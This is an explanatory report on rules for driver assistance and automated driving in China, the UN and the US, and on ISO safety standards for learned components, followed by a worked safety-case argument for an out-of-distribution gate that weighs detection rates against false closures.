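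China's mandatory standard for driver assistance, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026), it covers single-lane, multi-lane and navigation-assisted systems. Its requirements include data recording, communication with the driver and user training. About 70 per cent of new passenger cars in China had combined driver assistance in 2026. *People's Daily* (2026) reports that assessors will use track tests, road tests and document checks.

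A separate Chinese standard, GB 44721-2026, applies to Levels 3 and 4, where the system does the driving. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that such a system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. If the person responsible for taking over from a Level 3 system does not, the car must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre.

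In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA can act afterwards through investigations and recalls. No federal standard appears to specify how a driving system must respond when it leaves its operational design domain (ODD). NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and published a notice on 31 July 2026 inviting comments on which topics to cover (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

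| Text | Applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping | In force since January 2021, revised since |
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver assistance | In force since September 2024, amended since |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems | Approved by the forum, objection period runs to the end of January 2027 |
| GB 47955-2026 | Driver assistance in China | Issued, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
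| GB 44721-2026 | Levels 3 and 4 in China | Issued, applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and all types from 1 July 2028 |
| Updated US guidance | Automated driving systems | In preparation, voluntary |

### Unknown hazards and learned components

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers dangers that arise without any part of the car failing. For example, a camera may work perfectly while the model misreads a wet road in low sun. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. For known hazardous scenarios, developers can change the design or narrow the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to operate, until the remaining risk is acceptable.

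Developers cannot deal with hazards they do not know about, so they have to search for them through long test drives, varied simulations and monitoring after sale. They then have to argue that the risk from the hazards still unknown is low enough.

The statistical Good–Turing estimate gives a rough rate at which new kinds of conditions will confuse a model. If developers record 40 kinds that occur exactly once in 10,000 hours of test driving, new kinds should appear at about 40/10,000 an hour, or one every 250 hours. The estimate assumes that future driving resembles the test drives. It also depends on how finely the developers divide conditions into kinds, and it does not measure how dangerous a new kind will be.

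ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Developers have to derive a learned component's safety requirements from those for the whole car. For example, the component may have a limit on how often it can miss a pedestrian in given conditions. Developers also have to specify what the training and test data must contain, analyse the causes of model errors, test whether the component meets its requirements, assemble the evidence into a safety argument, and monitor the component in use. A gate is one way to limit the harm from model errors, but the document lets developers choose the technique.

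These two documents and the two UN regulations in force do not require a learned OOD detector. The published summaries of draft Regulation 185 and the Chinese standards don't mention such a requirement either. The texts require a result, such as handing back control safely in fog. A learned detector might help to achieve that, but a visibility sensor or a map could sometimes do so more simply. The ISO documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

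A maker could try to declare a threshold on the novelty score as a system boundary under Regulation 171, since boundaries must be verifiable or measurable. But the maker must also explain the boundaries to drivers in language a non-technical audience can understand. "The latent representation is unusual" would not help a driver decide when to use the system, so the maker would still need to describe the conditions that make the gate close.

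### A safety argument for a gate

Where no rule prescribes a gate, the maker has to justify it in a safety case. Hodge and colleagues describe a safety case as documented evidence joined by a structured chain of arguments. The case must show that the developers built the system properly and that the system will remain safe throughout its use. The argument for a gate needs four claims.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Main weakness |
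|---|---|---|
| The developers have identified the relevant shifts | A list based on the ODD, gaps in the training data, sensor faults and road logs, with an estimate of how often new kinds appear | Nobody can list conditions that nobody has thought of or recorded |
| The gate detects them in time (**weakest link**) | Detection rate and delay for each kind of shift, at a threshold fixed in advance | Success on tested shifts may not carry over to others |
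| The fallback is safe | Closed-loop tests and driver studies that start when the gate closes | The fallback may need the same sensor, or a faster driver |
| False alarms do not create new hazards | Their rate in silent trials, and their effects in closed-loop tests and driver studies | Harm may be rare, and drivers may learn to ignore alerts |

The claims depend on one another. Let h be the number of hazardous shifts per hour, counting only those in which using the forecast would cause harm. The gate detects a share d of them in time, and the fallback prevents the harm in a share f of the detected cases. If there are n false closures per hour and each has a probability q of causing similar harm, the gate reduces harm overall only if

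h · d · f > n · q.

Suppose a hazardous shift occurs once every 1,000 hours, d is 0.8 and f is 0.9. The gate then prevents 0.72 harmful events per 1,000 hours. If it closes falsely once an hour, the gate is worthwhile only if fewer than about one false closure in 1,400 causes similar harm. If it closes falsely once every 100 hours, the limit is about one in 14. A gate with a quiet fallback can therefore close falsely much more often than one that brakes hard and still be worthwhile.

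The second claim is the weakest because developers can measure d only for shifts they have identified. Suppose the gate detects 80 per cent of the identified shifts, but 30 per cent of the hazardous shifts on the road are of kinds the developers missed. The identified kinds contribute 56 percentage points to d. The others could add anything from 0 to 30, so d lies between 56 and 86 per cent. Further tests on identified shifts, such as fog and snow, would make the 56 more precise but would not narrow that range.

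Hodge and colleagues describe the same problem from a safety engineering perspective. Developers may not fully know the environment at design time, and results from tests done then may not hold on the road. The theorems of Fang and colleagues imply that the safety case must also state and defend an assumption linking the untested shifts to the tested ones.

In driver assistance, the third claim may be almost as weak. Regulation 171 lets the system stop assisting without a fixed minimum notice, so the maker has to show that drivers can cope with the shortest notice the gate would give. Tests with drivers who expect trouble would overstate how well drivers cope. In automated driving, the equivalent evidence is a test in which the car completes the whole minimum risk manoeuvre without the withheld forecast.

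The argument also has to hold after the car goes on sale. Hodge and colleagues recommend planning how to respond to a monitor's alerts, including what to do immediately, how to assess the impact and how to correct the problem. Under Regulation 171, makers must report at least once a year how often systems deactivated themselves after exceeding a boundary. If a maker treated the gate's closures as exceeding a boundary, this count would include them, but it would not show how many were unnecessary or how many boundaries the system failed to detect.

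Crash reports can reveal some cases the gate missed. The maker must notify the authority of any crash it learns of that caused an injury needing medical care or set off an airbag, if the system was on at the time or in the five seconds before. If the gate switched the system off three seconds before such a crash, the maker would still have to report it. Investigators would also need the gate's scores from before the switch-off to tell whether it detected the danger late or switched the system off for another reason.
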